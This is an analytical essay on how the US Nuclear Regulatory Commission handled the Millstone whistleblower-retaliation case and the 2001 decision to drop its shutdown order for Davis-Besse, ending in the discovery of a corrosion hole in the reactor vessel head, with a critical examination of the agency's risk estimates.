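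In December 1995 the NRC set up a review group of employees with no close connection to Millstone to examine ten years of such complaints. The NRC (1996) published a summary in October 1996. The group found that Millstone had not tolerated dissent for at least several years, and that the company's managers had known about every problem the group identified, often from their own studies. Most of the complaints mattered little for safety, but a few proved important.

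The group also criticised the NRC. Some staff had regarded workers' allegations as "a necessary burden which detracted from more important responsibilities". Connecticut's council reprinted the detailed findings:

- One worker complained of discrimination in October 1989 and got the NRC's first letter about it in May 1993.
- The NRC did not follow up another worker's allegation for a year.
- In 1990 and again in 1995, NRC inspectors reported that workers were not afraid to speak up, while the company's own studies from the same periods found the opposite.

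The last of these is the most troubling for a regulator that depends on tips. The group thought that employees were unlikely to answer honestly when NRC inspectors asked them directly whether they feared retaliation, and that inspectors were generally not qualified to detect that fear.

The council concluded that the NRC "must share responsibility" for letting these conditions continue for years. The council was not entirely independent, since one of its 14 members was a vice president of Northeast Utilities, but the NRC's own findings support the criticism. Those findings also help explain why the agency needed someone else to oversee how Northeast treated its workers.

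The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company*, issued on 24 October 1996, gave Northeast 60 days to produce and begin a plan for handling safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and 30 days to propose an outside organisation to oversee the plan. Unlike the August order, this one did not depend on the company's prior consent, and Northeast could have demanded a hearing.

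The NRC had to approve the outside organisation, whose members could have no direct previous involvement in the activities they would oversee. They had free access to the site and reported to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least quarterly. If a worker brought them a safety concern, they were to encourage the worker to take it to the company or, failing that, to the NRC. If the worker refused both, they had to pass the concern to the NRC. They had to protect the worker's identity but could not withhold it from the NRC. The oversight would last until the company's conduct satisfied the NRC.

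Northeast proposed Little Harbor Consultants, and the NRC approved the firm in April 1997. According to *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), the consultants held structured interviews with employees in the summer of 1997 and again in February 1998. They judged the plant against 12 attributes of a strong safety culture, and in April 1998 they found it acceptable for restart.

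This evidence was less objective than a count of design faults. Northeast's managers had used the phrase "isolate cynics" in a planning document for 1998, which suggests that some of them still saw critics as the problem. The commissioners held a closed meeting about it. Connecticut's council said that whether the culture had changed enough was "a subjective judgement", and reported that some employees still did not feel comfortable raising concerns with management.

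### Restarting Unit 3

NRC staff recommended restarting Unit 3 in May 1998, although some work was unfinished. A team of 14 inspectors had found two valves out of position and weak operator performance while the plant was heating up. The NRC (1998) announced that the commissioners had authorised the restart and moved Unit 3 back to Category 2 after an eight-hour briefing in June. They assigned Callan to confirm that the company had completed the remaining work.

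Callan gave final approval on 29 June. According to Nuclear Engineering International, state regulators had threatened to stop counting Unit 3 among the assets used to set Northeast's customer rates unless the reactor was running by 1 July. Despite the suspicious timing, the deadline applied to the company, not the NRC, and the agency had by then been reviewing the plant for two years.

The reactor started in July. By December its operators had shut it down by hand three times because of problems with water chemistry and the condenser, which turns used steam back into water. They had also stopped it to repair a leaking valve. Travers considered this typical of a plant returning from such a long outage.

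### Jackson's partial dissent

In January 1999 NRC staff asked the commissioners to end the October 1996 order. Travers (1999) argued in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* that Northeast had kept up its improvements for seven months with minimal help from Little Harbor, and that fewer workers were taking complaints to the NRC. Northeast promised to keep hiring Little Harbor for occasional audits.

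That promise conflicted with Little Harbor's contract, which barred the firm from working for Northeast Utilities for 12 months after the order ended, so that it would have no reason to flatter a future client. The staff agreed to waive the bar because the firm had been suitably critical and local residents trusted it. The waiver was probably harmless in this case, but a future reviewer who expects one has a reason to flatter the company it is reviewing.

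The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999) shows that four commissioners voted to end the order and Jackson dissented in part. She agreed that the plant had improved. However, the staff were relying partly on the continuing audits to justify lifting the order, so she wanted a modified order or the plant's licence to require them until the Commission had decided on Unit 2 and Northeast had finished a major reorganisation.

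Commissioner Greta Dicus replied that ending the order would give the company a chance to show its commitment. Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield supported ending it mainly because Northeast had done what the order required, though he too relied partly on the audits and wanted the company to reconfirm them.

Jackson's argument was stronger than the majority's. The majority had a fair point that an order that continues after the company has met its terms gives other operators less reason to cooperate. But Northeast had a long record of improvement programmes that it did not carry through, and her proposal would have placed little burden on it if it meant to keep its promise. Four weeks after the vote, the NRC found, in cases opened in 1996 and 1997, that Northeast had discriminated against a Millstone supervisor for protected activity.

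### Unit 2, Unit 1 and the penalties

The NRC (1999) authorised Unit 2's restart on 29 April. Northeast had to pause at about 30, 50, 75 and 90 per cent of full power and discuss its results with the agency before going further. A state judge had temporarily blocked the restart two days earlier, after an environmental group argued that it would endanger winter flounder in the bay. The reactor began producing power again in mid-May. Northeast had closed Unit 1 permanently in 1998.

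The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (December 1997) set a fine of $2.1 million, then a record. Almost half was for failing to properly correct problems, many of which Northeast's own staff had already identified. The NRC acknowledged the violations had caused no actual harm to the public, and said the fine might have been higher if the reactors had not been shut for so long.

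The shutdown was by far the heavier penalty. Repair costs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted Northeast Utilities, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017). A regulator that can impose such losses can demand thorough repairs, but it has a duty not to keep a plant closed longer than safety requires.

On 25 May 1999, almost four years after Galatis filed his petition, the NRC cited Northeast for one more violation. It had investigated the petition's claim that Northeast knowingly ran Unit 1 in breach of its licence. The NRC imposed no further fine and concluded that it had, in effect, granted the petition's request for enforcement.

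## Why did the NRC drop its order to shut Davis-Besse?

The NRC dropped the order because the plant's operator offered to shut down six weeks earlier than planned and take some extra precautions until then, and NRC staff thought a serious accident was unlikely in the meantime. The agency's Inspector General later concluded that the NRC had made the decision largely to save the company money, but the commissioners denied this.

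Davis-Besse was still running, unlike the Millstone reactors. To shut it down, the NRC would have had to act on evidence from other plants while the operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, argued for waiting.

### Cracked nozzles at Oconee

A domed steel lid, called the reactor vessel head, covers the vessel that holds the core. At Davis-Besse the lid was more than six inches thick, and 69 metal tubes called nozzles passed through it. The nozzles carry the mechanisms that move the control rods, and welds near the lid's inner surface hold the nozzles in place against the pressure of the water below. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction but can corrode ordinary steel, so a thin layer of stainless steel lines the inside of the lid.

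Since 1993 operators had been finding cracks that ran along the length of such nozzles. The NRC did not consider these urgent, because they would normally cause a noticeable leak long before anything broke. A crack that runs around a nozzle is more dangerous, because if it goes all the way around above the weld, the pressure can push the nozzle out of the lid and let coolant escape through the hole.

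In February 2001, workers at Oconee Unit 3 in South Carolina found traces of dried boric acid around nine nozzles. Two of the nozzles had cracks reaching about 165 degrees around the tube. These cracks and a similar find at Oconee Unit 2 in April were the first such cracks reported at a US reactor of this type.

The cracks had been easy to miss. According to the draft order that Travers sent the commissioners, an ultrasonic test had measured one of them as extending only 59 degrees around the nozzle. The nozzles leaked less than a gallon a year, far too little for a plant's instruments to detect. The NRC's required inspections did not involve removing the insulation above the lid. To find out whether a reactor had these cracks, its operator had to shut it down and inspect it properly.

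### A deadline without a technical basis

On 3 August 2001 the NRC sent a bulletin to the operators of all 69 reactors of this type. It identified 12 reactors as the most likely to have cracks. Operators had already found cracks at five of them, and the other seven closely resembled Oconee Unit 3 in age and operating temperature. The NRC asked the operators of these 12 to inspect every nozzle by 31 December. An operator must reply to a bulletin but does not have to inspect, and any operator that wanted to wait could explain why its reactor would still meet the rules.

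NRC staff chose 31 December mainly because it was the end of the year. The Inspector General's report, *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), quoted an NRC engineer as saying there was "no magical technical basis" for the date. Few people and machines in the country could do the inspections, and staff wanted to give operators time to book them without undue expense.

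FirstEnergy replied on 4 September that it would inspect Davis-Besse at the reactor's next refuelling outage, due to begin on 30 March 2002. By 1 November the operators of ten of the 12 reactors had inspected them or agreed to do so before the deadline. The other two were Davis-Besse and D.C. Cook Unit 2, which the NRC let run until 19 January because it had been shut for about a month that autumn and its cracks had had less time to grow.

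The prospect of an order probably helped to persuade the others. In July 2002 the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), an anti-nuclear group, published *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, an analysis of internal NRC emails. In it, Paul Gunter of NIRS and David Lochbaum argued that the threat had made Dominion Energy shut down two reactors for inspection, but that FirstEnergy called the NRC's bluff.

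They traced the failure to 31 October, when NRC managers decided that any order should take effect at the end of December rather than immediately. One manager wrote in an email that the agency could justify an immediate shutdown, but it would "clearly be punitive" to make a plant sit idle for a month while it waited for inspection equipment. Because the NRC had accepted the danger until an arbitrary date, it struggled to explain why it could not accept it for a little longer. In November, the commissioners' advisers asked the staff why 5 January was worse than 31 December.

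But that objection would rule out any deadline. Cracks grow, and the chance of an accident adds up week by week. A regulator can allow a few weeks for practical reasons without having to allow a few more. The staff could have said so, but they tried to defend the date on technical grounds, which was impossible. The Inspector General thought this argument had distracted them from their own finding that, without an inspection, they lacked reasonable assurance that the public was protected.

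### The finished order

By mid-November the evidence from other plants was strong. Babcock & Wilcox had designed seven US reactors then in operation, including Davis-Besse. Operators had inspected the other six and found cracked nozzles at all of them, and three had the more dangerous kind of crack. On 8 November a FirstEnergy vice president conceded to the NRC that there was "a high likelihood" of leaks at Davis-Besse, according to an internal message quoted by NIRS.

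Samuel Collins, the director of the NRC's reactor office, sent a draft order to Travers on 16 November, and Travers passed a revised version to the commissioners on 21 November. The NRC's engineers and enforcement office had approved the order, and the agency's lawyers had no objection. Collins could have signed it on 29 November, after the five-working-day wait and a public holiday.

Collins told the Inspector General a year later that he had never been ready to sign the order. He said he had lacked a regulatory basis for it and had sent it up to warn the commissioners that an order might be necessary. His account is hard to reconcile with his covering memo, which called it "unacceptable" for the plant to run past 31 December without the inspections. Nobody else the Inspector General interviewed mentioned any such doubt. Collins did have a point about timing, because his memo of 21 November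 also told Travers that the staff were still open to new information that would justify a later date.

Some NRC officials were nervous about defending an order in court. One told the Inspector General that the agency tried to be sure of winning before it acted, and that Davis-Besse was a grey area. But FirstEnergy's president said that shortly before 21 November he had told Collins an order was unnecessary, because if the NRC's engineers remained unconvinced, the company would shut down before 31 December and needed only a telephone call to do so. Collins confirmed that the company had offered to stop voluntarily.

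### The telephone call

On about 27 November, on Collins's instructions, a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president by telephone that a shutdown order was with the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the NRC not to issue it. The company sent a list of steps it could take that afternoon and presented it the next day at a public meeting in Rockville, Maryland.

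The NRC gave up much of its bargaining power by asking FirstEnergy for alternatives to a shutdown. The company had said it would shut the reactor down if the engineers remained unconvinced, and the draft order showed that they still had doubts. The request signaled that the NRC preferred a deal to a shutdown, and it left FirstEnergy to define the deal's terms.

Parts of the deal had been under discussion for several days. According to an NRC memo of 21 November, the president had told Collins that a shutdown before February would hurt the company, and that February would be easier because replacement fuel would be available. On 26 November an NRC engineer was working out what a lower operating temperature would achieve.

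### What FirstEnergy offered

The most valuable concession was the date. FirstEnergy agreed to stop by 16 February 2002 instead of 30 March, and said it could not start refuelling any sooner because the fuel would not arrive. Rich Barrett of the NRC compared the options in an email on 27 November, quoted by NIRS, in which he counted a month of crack growth at the normal temperature as one unit:

- Stopping on 31 December would allow 1 unit of growth.
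- Stopping at the end of March would allow 4 units.
- Stopping on 16 February, at the lower temperature that FirstEnergy proposed, would allow 2.1 units.

Barrett called this "a pretty good compromise". By his figures, the earlier date alone cut the growth from 4 units to 2.5, and the lower temperature cut it by only another 0.4. The deal still allowed about twice as much growth as the order would have.

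FirstEnergy offered to lower the temperature of the water leaving the reactor from 605°F to 598°F, which it said would slow crack growth by 16%. Allen Hiser, the NRC engineer who had checked the idea, estimated that this would reduce crack growth by about 0.8 degrees of arc per month, or less than two degrees by February. The worst cracks at Oconee had reached 165 degrees. One NRC official told GAO that so small a temperature change would do little over seven weeks, and dismissed the company's measures as "window dressing".

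NIRS was probably unfair to accuse FirstEnergy of making up the 16%, because the two estimates agree if cracks were growing by about five degrees a month. But the company was wrong to also present the change as a 16% cut in the chance that a cracked nozzle would lead to core damage. That chance depended heavily on how long the cracks already were, which nobody knew.

FirstEnergy also promised to postpone maintenance on the emergency pumps, so that more of them would be available if a nozzle failed. NIRS objected that operators usually defend maintenance on a running reactor by arguing that it makes equipment more reliable. Even if it does, a pump can't be used while it is being serviced, so postponing the work for a few weeks made some sense. But in July 2003 the NRC issued a preliminary finding that Davis-Besse's emergency cooling system had defects of "substantial safety significance",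 according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group. The system might not have worked properly in an accident even with every pump available.

FirstEnergy had already told the NRC that it would inspect every nozzle by eye in the spring. Its new promise to examine all the nozzles only moved the inspection up to February and added other tests.

NRC staff put the most weight on the last measure, a dedicated operator. If a nozzle failed, emergency pumps would start automatically and draw water from a large outdoor tank. Before the tank ran dry, operators would have to switch the pumps by hand to recycle the water collected at the bottom of the reactor building. Failure to make this switch accounted for about 80% of the estimated risk of core damage. FirstEnergy said a dedicated operator would reduce the risk from a cracked nozzle by 17%.

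NRC inspectors at the plant soon learned that by this the company meant briefing one of the operators already on shift, who would not need an NRC licence and would continue with rounds and other duties. Gareth Parry, an NRC risk analyst, wrote on 13 December that the whole control room crew would be concentrating on the switch in any case, and that he could not imagine another pair of eyes making a significant difference. The NRC had already formally accepted the deal on 4 December, and the staff settled for the briefing and a checklist.

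Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, later called this a misunderstanding that the agency had quickly resolved and that had not affected the staff's assessment of the risk. The Inspector General found no sign that anyone had redone the analysis after learning what the operator would actually do. Even if Meserve was right, his answer weakens the case for the deal. If the assessment came out the same with or without an extra person standing by, the measure the staff had valued most did very little to reduce the risk.

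### Two votes

After the public meeting on 28 November, between 12 and 16 NRC staff met for several hours to discuss the offer. An associate director asked them to vote on whether to accept it or go ahead with the order, and three people voted for the order. He then called a second vote on whether they thought a nozzle would fail, or some other serious event would happen, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely.

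The draft order was based on a lack of reasonable assurance, not a prediction of failure, so the unanimous vote did not address the reason for the order. NRC manager Brian Sheron nevertheless relied on that vote when he told radio reporter Karen Schaefer in 2002 that management had not overridden any staff.

The next day Collins spoke to the three who had voted for the order. They told him they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal dissent. He accepted the deal and told the commissioners that the staff and the company had resolved the matter. On 30 November his staff told the commissioners' advisers that the plant did not clearly meet four of the five safety principles used to assess it, but that it could run safely until February.

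### The hole in the lid

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002 as agreed. Its workers found 24 cracks in five nozzles, and nine went all the way through the metal. Only one crack ran around a nozzle, and it was just over an inch long and went about halfway through the metal. The NRC's engineers had expected cracking of roughly this extent.

On 5 March, while workers were repairing one of the nozzles, their cutting machine unexpectedly turned 15 degrees. They found that the nozzle had tilted against its neighbour because the steel that should have held it was gone. The NRC inspection team's report (NRC, 2002) described a cavity five to seven inches long and four to five inches wide. Boric acid leaking from the cracked nozzle had eaten through the full thickness of the lid, leaving only the stainless steel lining to hold in the reactor's water over an area of about 30 square inches.

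That lining was between 0.24 and 0.38 inches thick. Its designers had meant it to resist corrosion, not pressure, and it had bulged upward by about an eighth of an inch. GAO reported that it also showed signs of cracking. In May 2004 the NRC preliminarily estimated that the reactor could have run for another two to 13 months before the lid failed. At the low end of that estimate, running the reactor for six more weeks, as FirstEnergy originally planned, would have left two or three weeks before failure.

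The NRC's inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years. If so, the hole was probably already large when the order would have taken effect, and a December inspection would have found it seven weeks sooner. In 2007 the NRC learned that FirstEnergy had hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the damage for a dispute with its insurer. Exponent concluded that the hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks, in which case much of the damage might have happened during the extra time the NRC had granted. The inspectors' estimate is more convincing, because rust and boric acid had been turning up around the plant since the late 1990s, and the NRC noted that FirstEnergy did not explain how this evidence fitted Exponent's estimate.

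The NRC was much firmer once the reactor had stopped. On 13 March it issued a confirmatory action letter that required FirstEnergy to get NRC approval before restarting, and it set up a special panel to oversee the work. FirstEnergy replaced the lid and the plant's management. The panel also made the company assess whether its staff put safety ahead of production, and doubts about whether they did helped to delay the restart until March 2004. According to the NRC, extra inspections continued through 2009. The closure cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, while a routine refuelling outage cost about $60 million. An order in December would not have saved that money, since the company would have had to repair the same lid.

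### Was it about money?

The Inspector General, Hubert Bell, reported on 30 December 2002 that a desire to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy had driven the delay "in large part". The company had told senior officials what an extra shutdown would cost when one was already planned within months. It had also warned that a winter shutdown might affect electricity supplies in north-western Ohio, and that a separate inspection would expose workers to more radiation. One official told Bell that the staff had considered the large cost to FirstEnergy, particularly if an inspection found no cracks.

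Collins did not deny taking cost into account. Reducing unnecessary burdens on operators was one of the NRC's four performance goals, and he said the agency should consider the "business case" whenever it could do so while maintaining safety. Bell accepted that the decision served this goal but found it defeated the purpose of the bulletin, which was to get the most vulnerable reactors inspected promptly.

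Meserve replied for all the commissioners nine days later. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (Meserve, 2003), he called Bell's report "seriously inaccurate and misleading" and its release a disservice. He argued that the NRC considers cost only once it is satisfied that a plant is safe, and that the staff had agreed unanimously that Davis-Besse could run safely until February. The bulletin had always allowed operators to justify a later date. The draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to do so, and the company's offer had made the order unnecessary.

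Meserve also pointed out that the inspection had proved the staff right about the cracks. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge them by the corrosion, which they had not known about. This is a fair defence of their estimate but a weaker defence of their decision to postpone the inspection. The draft order had argued that operators needed to inspect soon to rule out "conditions worse than those found to date". Even without foreseeing the corrosion, the staff could have known that a reactor nobody had properly examined might have unexpected problems.

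Meserve's defence also contradicted Collins. He had "no doubt" that the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date, and said that no senior staff member recalled Collins raising doubts about its basis. If Meserve was right, the NRC had a sound order ready and chose not to use it. By Collins's account, he had the power to sign the order but didn't think he could defend it when he sent it to the commissioners.

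The commissioners partly accepted one criticism, agreeing that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood what FirstEnergy was promising. Nobody had kept minutes, an attendance list or a record of the votes at the meeting on 28 November. When the NRC accepted the deal, it promised the company a written assessment in the near future, but didn't send one until December 2002. An NRC manager called the delay an oversight. The assessment explained why the agency had expected only modest cracking, nine months after it had learned that this expectation was right.

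The NRC denied that money had driven the decision, and GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute that denial. GAO said it could not judge whether the decision was reasonable, because the NRC had no guidance on shutdowns and had not documented the decision well enough.

Both accounts may be largely right. The main reasons for running past 31 December were practical and financial: the cost of a second outage, the fuel delivery and the shortage of inspection equipment. Bell was probably right that these reasons led the NRC to look for an alternative to its order. He did not show that the staff knowingly accepted a serious danger to save the company money, and their vote suggests they saw none. But Meserve's claim that safety came first does not fit the sequence of events well. On 21 November the NRC's written position was that it lacked reasonable assurance. Eight days later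 it was satisfied, although it had gained only an earlier date and some precautions that several of its staff thought were worth little.

### What the company told the NRC

FirstEnergy's case for waiting relied heavily on its own past inspections. According to NIRS, an NRC employee noted on 3 October 2001 that the company claimed to have examined the whole lid. On 11 October FirstEnergy told the commissioners' advisers that it had checked all the nozzles on video from the previous two outages and found none of the deposits a leak would leave.

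By the end of October, the company had given the NRC very different figures. It had examined 65 of the 69 nozzles in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000, and had never examined four of them. Boric acid had hidden many of the others, and the company blamed this on leaks from equipment above the lid. The NRC's engineers considered the photographs poor, and the draft order gave the old inspections little or no weight.

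The NRC had the corrected numbers a month before it made the deal, so the false claims about coverage probably did less to win the delay than the later prosecutions might suggest. The company's account of the lid's condition mattered more. During the 2000 outage, workers had not removed all the boric acid when the schedule required them to restart the reactor, but work orders and later company reports recorded the job as done. In April 2005 the NRC barred an engineer from working at licensed plants for deliberately giving inaccurate information about that cleaning (NRC 2005).

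Sheron told Schaefer that the NRC would have shut the plant immediately if it had known about the hole. FirstEnergy had not seen the hole either, but the NRC would have learned from accurate reports that acid had been sitting on the lid for years.

The NRC had some of this evidence already. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown one of the agency's resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember it, but told GAO that he would not have thought it significant. There were other signs:

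- Between late 1998 and May 2001, workers had to clean boric acid off the reactor building's air coolers 28 times. They had seldom needed to before.
- Acid and rust kept clogging the filters on the radiation monitors. In 1999 NRC inspectors described this as a "distraction to plant personnel".
- After a repair in 1999, the reactor still lost between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons of water a minute from unknown places, compared with about 0.06 in earlier years. The NRC's limit was one gallon, so its inspectors did not pursue the difference.

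The NRC regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer, so it sent fewer inspectors to Davis-Besse and spent less time on the plant at its assessment meetings. Staff shortages and troubled plants elsewhere also drew its attention away. The plant's good ratings came partly from this limited scrutiny, and they gave the NRC less reason to increase it. The NRC also lacked the years of bad ratings that had helped to justify the shutdown order at Peach Bottom.

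When GAO criticised its oversight, the NRC answered that it has to rely heavily on operators for complete and accurate information. This is true of any agency with a few inspectors at a site where the operator produces several thousand problem reports a year. But the draft order would have reduced that reliance, because it required FirstEnergy to show the condition of every nozzle before the reactor could run again. The compromise increased it, because for seven weeks the NRC depended on the company's promises and the company's estimates of how much they would help. The company had also supplied one of the two main numbers in the NRC's risk calculation.

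### Fines and prosecutions

In April 2005 the NRC proposed to fine FirstEnergy $5.45 million. Its press release, *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005), called this the largest single fine it had ever proposed. It was more than double the Millstone fine of 1997. According to The Engineer's *Nuclear fine*, $5 million was for restarting the reactor in May 2000 without finding and stopping the leaks, and the other $450,000 was for further violations, including the inaccurate information. ENN's *FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Pays NRC Fine* reported that the company paid and accepted full responsibility.

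Federal prosecutors treated the misinformation more seriously. In January 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects, and in return the government deferred its prosecution. The company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC while trying to persuade it that the plant could safely run past 31 December 2001, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million*. A grand jury also indicted two former employees and a former contractor, alleging that they had falsely assured the NRC that past inspections were good enough to keep the plant running safely until February 2002, according to EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* (2006).

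The two penalties totaled about 5% of what the closure had cost. They came more than three years after the autumn of 2001, when the NRC was deciding whether to shut down the reactor and needed accurate reports from the company. The threat of punishment had not made those reports reliable.

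## Was the evidence strong enough to order Davis-Besse shut?

The evidence was strong enough under the NRC's own regulations, which required only adequate evidence of a potentially hazardous condition to justify an order. Nobody had seen a leak at Davis-Besse, but inspections of similar reactors indicated that one was very likely. It is harder to say whether the danger was great enough to require an order, because the NRC's estimate of the risk was weak and left out the corrosion that later proved to be the main hazard.

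### Evidence from similar reactors

All six other reactors of Davis-Besse's design had cracked and leaking nozzles, and three had circumferential cracks, which run around the nozzle. In the draft order that Travers sent to the commissioners, NRC staff also counted 13 reactors, of various designs, that had already had cracks or were highly susceptible to them. Operators had recently inspected ten of these and found cracks at nine.

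The Davis-Besse licence banned leaks like these, and according to its explanatory notes, even a tiny leak "may be indicative of an impending gross failure".

Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for predicting the next case from earlier ones, gives a rough idea of how strong this evidence was. If something has happened in *s* out of *n* cases, the rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next case at (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). As an illustration:

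- Six of six sister reactors had leaking nozzles, so the chance for the seventh is 7/8, or about 88%.
- Three of the six had circumferential cracks, so the chance of those is 4/8, or 50%.
- Nine of ten reactors in the wider group had cracks, which gives 10/12, or about 83%.

The rule assumes that, before the first inspection, every possible rate of cracking was equally likely. That probably understates the danger, because engineers already knew why this metal cracked in hot water. The rule also treats the reactors as independent draws from the same population, which ignores anything specific to Davis-Besse. FirstEnergy could have disputed this, since it had reported no leaks from its earlier inspections. But those inspections had missed many of the nozzles, and the NRC's engineers gave them little weight.

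FirstEnergy's own analysis gave a similar result. According to GAO's consultants, three professors of engineering, the company started from 16 leaking nozzles found at five sister reactors. It assumed that all 16 leaks had begun within the last two fuel cycles, a total of 15 reactor-years, which gives about 1.1 new leaks per reactor per year. At that rate, the chance that Davis-Besse had developed at least one leak since its last outage in spring 2000 was also a little over 80%. The company's estimates ranged from one leaking nozzle to nine, depending on the method. By its own figures, FirstEnergy was therefore asking to keep running a reactor that was probably in breach of its licence.

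A leak alone did not mean that an accident was close. All six sister reactors had leaked without losing a nozzle, and NRC staff acknowledged in the draft order that no inspection had found a nozzle about to fail. To judge the danger, the staff also needed to know how likely a nozzle was to break and what would happen if it did.

### The NRC's risk estimate

NRC staff tried to answer this question with a probabilistic risk assessment, which multiplies the chances of successive failures. In the accident they considered, a nozzle would break away and leave a hole two to four inches wide. Coolant would pour out, and the fuel would be damaged if the emergency cooling then failed.

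According to GAO, the NRC put the frequency of a break at 0.02 a year, or once in 50 years. For the chance that such a break would lead to core damage, it used FirstEnergy's figure of 0.0027, or about 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives an extra core damage frequency of 5.4 in 100,000 a year, or about once in 18,500 years.

The second number was fairly solid, since a national laboratory had independently calculated 0.0025 for the NRC. The first was much weaker. FirstEnergy had estimated it at about 0.0026 a year, assuming that its past inspections would have missed only 5% of leaks. NRC staff assumed those inspections were far less reliable, kept the company's assumptions about how cracks grow, and got 0.034. An NRC analyst, Jin Chung, then lowered this to 0.02 to "reflect best estimate rather than 75 percentile fracture mechanics", which meant replacing a pessimistic assumption about cracking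 with a middling one. More than two years later, the NRC could not give GAO's consultants a fuller explanation.

The table applies the same 0.0027 to each of the three estimates and counts seven weeks as 0.13 of a year.

| Estimate | Nozzle failures per year | Core damage per year | Core damage in seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | 0.0026 | 7 in a million | 0.9 in a million |
| NRC, before adjustment | 0.034 | 92 in a million | 12 in a million |
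| NRC, as used | 0.02 | 54 in a million | 7 in a million |

FirstEnergy also wrongly left the four nozzles at the centre of the lid out of its calculation, because a contractor had judged that they could not develop circumferential cracks. Workers inspecting the lid in 2002 found cracks right through the walls of three central nozzles, one of which also had the only circumferential crack on the lid.

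The NRC had asked William Shack of Argonne National Laboratory for a separate analysis. He modelled how many nozzles were cracked, how long the cracks were and how fast they would grow. Staff set his results aside as unfinished, but NRC documents named him as the source of a nozzle failure figure that did not match those he had supplied.

For seven weeks of operation, the NRC's annual rate gives about 7 in a million, but GAO reported that the agency used 5 in a million. Part of the gap comes from treating seven weeks as a tenth of a year, which gives 5.4 in a million. The NRC told GAO that it reduced 5.4 to 5.0 to account for uncertainties. This makes little sense, because uncertainty is a reason to give a range, not a lower number. But these adjustments matter much less than the doubts about the 0.02.

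The NRC's figures also implied a roughly 1 in 400 chance that a nozzle would break off during the seven weeks. The agency put the chance at about 1 in 500 in an assessment it sent FirstEnergy in December 2002. The standard estimate for a break of this size at an ordinary reactor was 4 in 100,000 a year, so the NRC was assuming a rate 500 times higher than normal. Its regulations require the coolant's metal boundary to have an "extremely low probability" of rupture. GAO found that the NRC had not thought Davis-Besse needed to conform strictly to that rule.

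The estimated risk of core damage was low only because the NRC expected the emergency systems to work after the boundary had failed. Reactors have several layers of protection so that safety does not depend on just one. The NRC later found that the emergency cooling at Davis-Besse also had serious defects.

### Was the risk within the NRC's limits?

The NRC had no limit written for a running reactor with a suspected fault. Its staff used Regulatory Guide 1.174, which was meant for operators' requests to change their licences. The guide sorts changes by how much they add to a plant's core damage frequency:

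- The NRC would normally refuse an increase of more than 1 in 100,000 a year.
- It would consider an increase of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 a year, but only with further analysis.
- It would generally consider a smaller increase without further analysis.

The estimate for Davis-Besse was 5.4 in 100,000, more than five times the upper limit. An increase of that size would have roughly doubled the plant's normal core damage frequency, which was between 4 and 6.6 in 100,000 a year.

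In its formal reply to a draft of GAO's report, the NRC called this comparison wrong (NRC 2004). The reactor was going to run for only seven more weeks, so the NRC argued that the right figure was an average over the whole year, about 5 in a million. It described the higher figure as an "intermediate step" that would have applied only if Davis-Besse had run all year without an inspection. The NRC said GAO's method would treat seven weeks of operation as just as risky as a full year.

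GAO's consultants compared this averaging to a motorist who drives at 100 miles an hour a tenth of the time, leaves the car in the garage the rest of the time, and claims an average speed of 10 miles an hour. By averaging over ten years instead of one, the NRC could have made almost any risk look negligible. GAO found no record of the annual average before February 2004, by which time its consultants had already challenged the original figure.

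The NRC was right that duration matters. A licence change usually lasts for years, and a plant at the guide's upper limit for a year would add more risk than Davis-Besse did in seven weeks. But the agency chose a year that favoured the plant. It counted the months after the shutdown, when the nozzles would pose no risk, and ignored the months before 31 December, when the reactor had been running with the same suspected cracks. Even the lower figure falls in the guide's middle band, where the NRC was supposed to do further analysis.

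GAO also pointed to a guideline for temporarily relaxing technical specifications, which suggests a limit of 0.5 in a million. The NRC's estimate for the seven weeks was ten times that. The NRC replied that this limit was irrelevant to Davis-Besse because it applies to taking equipment out of service, often for a matter of hours. Neither guideline fitted the case well, which supports GAO's complaint that the NRC was deciding on a shutdown with rules written for other purposes.

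The NRC estimated that the suspect nozzles would add about 7 in a million to the risk of core damage if Davis-Besse ran for seven more weeks, until February. The plant's normal risk over seven weeks was between 5 and 9 in a million, so waiting added roughly as much risk as another seven weeks of ordinary operation. If the NRC's estimate was sound, its decision to wait was defensible.

### What the estimate left out

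The estimate was unsound because NRC staff considered only the chance that a circumferential crack would break a nozzle, and overlooked the possibility that leaking boric acid would eat away the lid, which is what happened. The leak probably came mainly from cracks running along the nozzles, which the staff had also left out of the analysis because they were unlikely to break anything.

The NRC answered that nobody had expected corrosion on this scale. The six sister reactors had leaked only small amounts of dry boric acid crystals, which do not corrode steel, and their lids were undamaged. The staff also believed that FirstEnergy had cleaned the lid during earlier outages. The NRC attributed the damage to a long leak combined with the caked deposits that the company had left in place.

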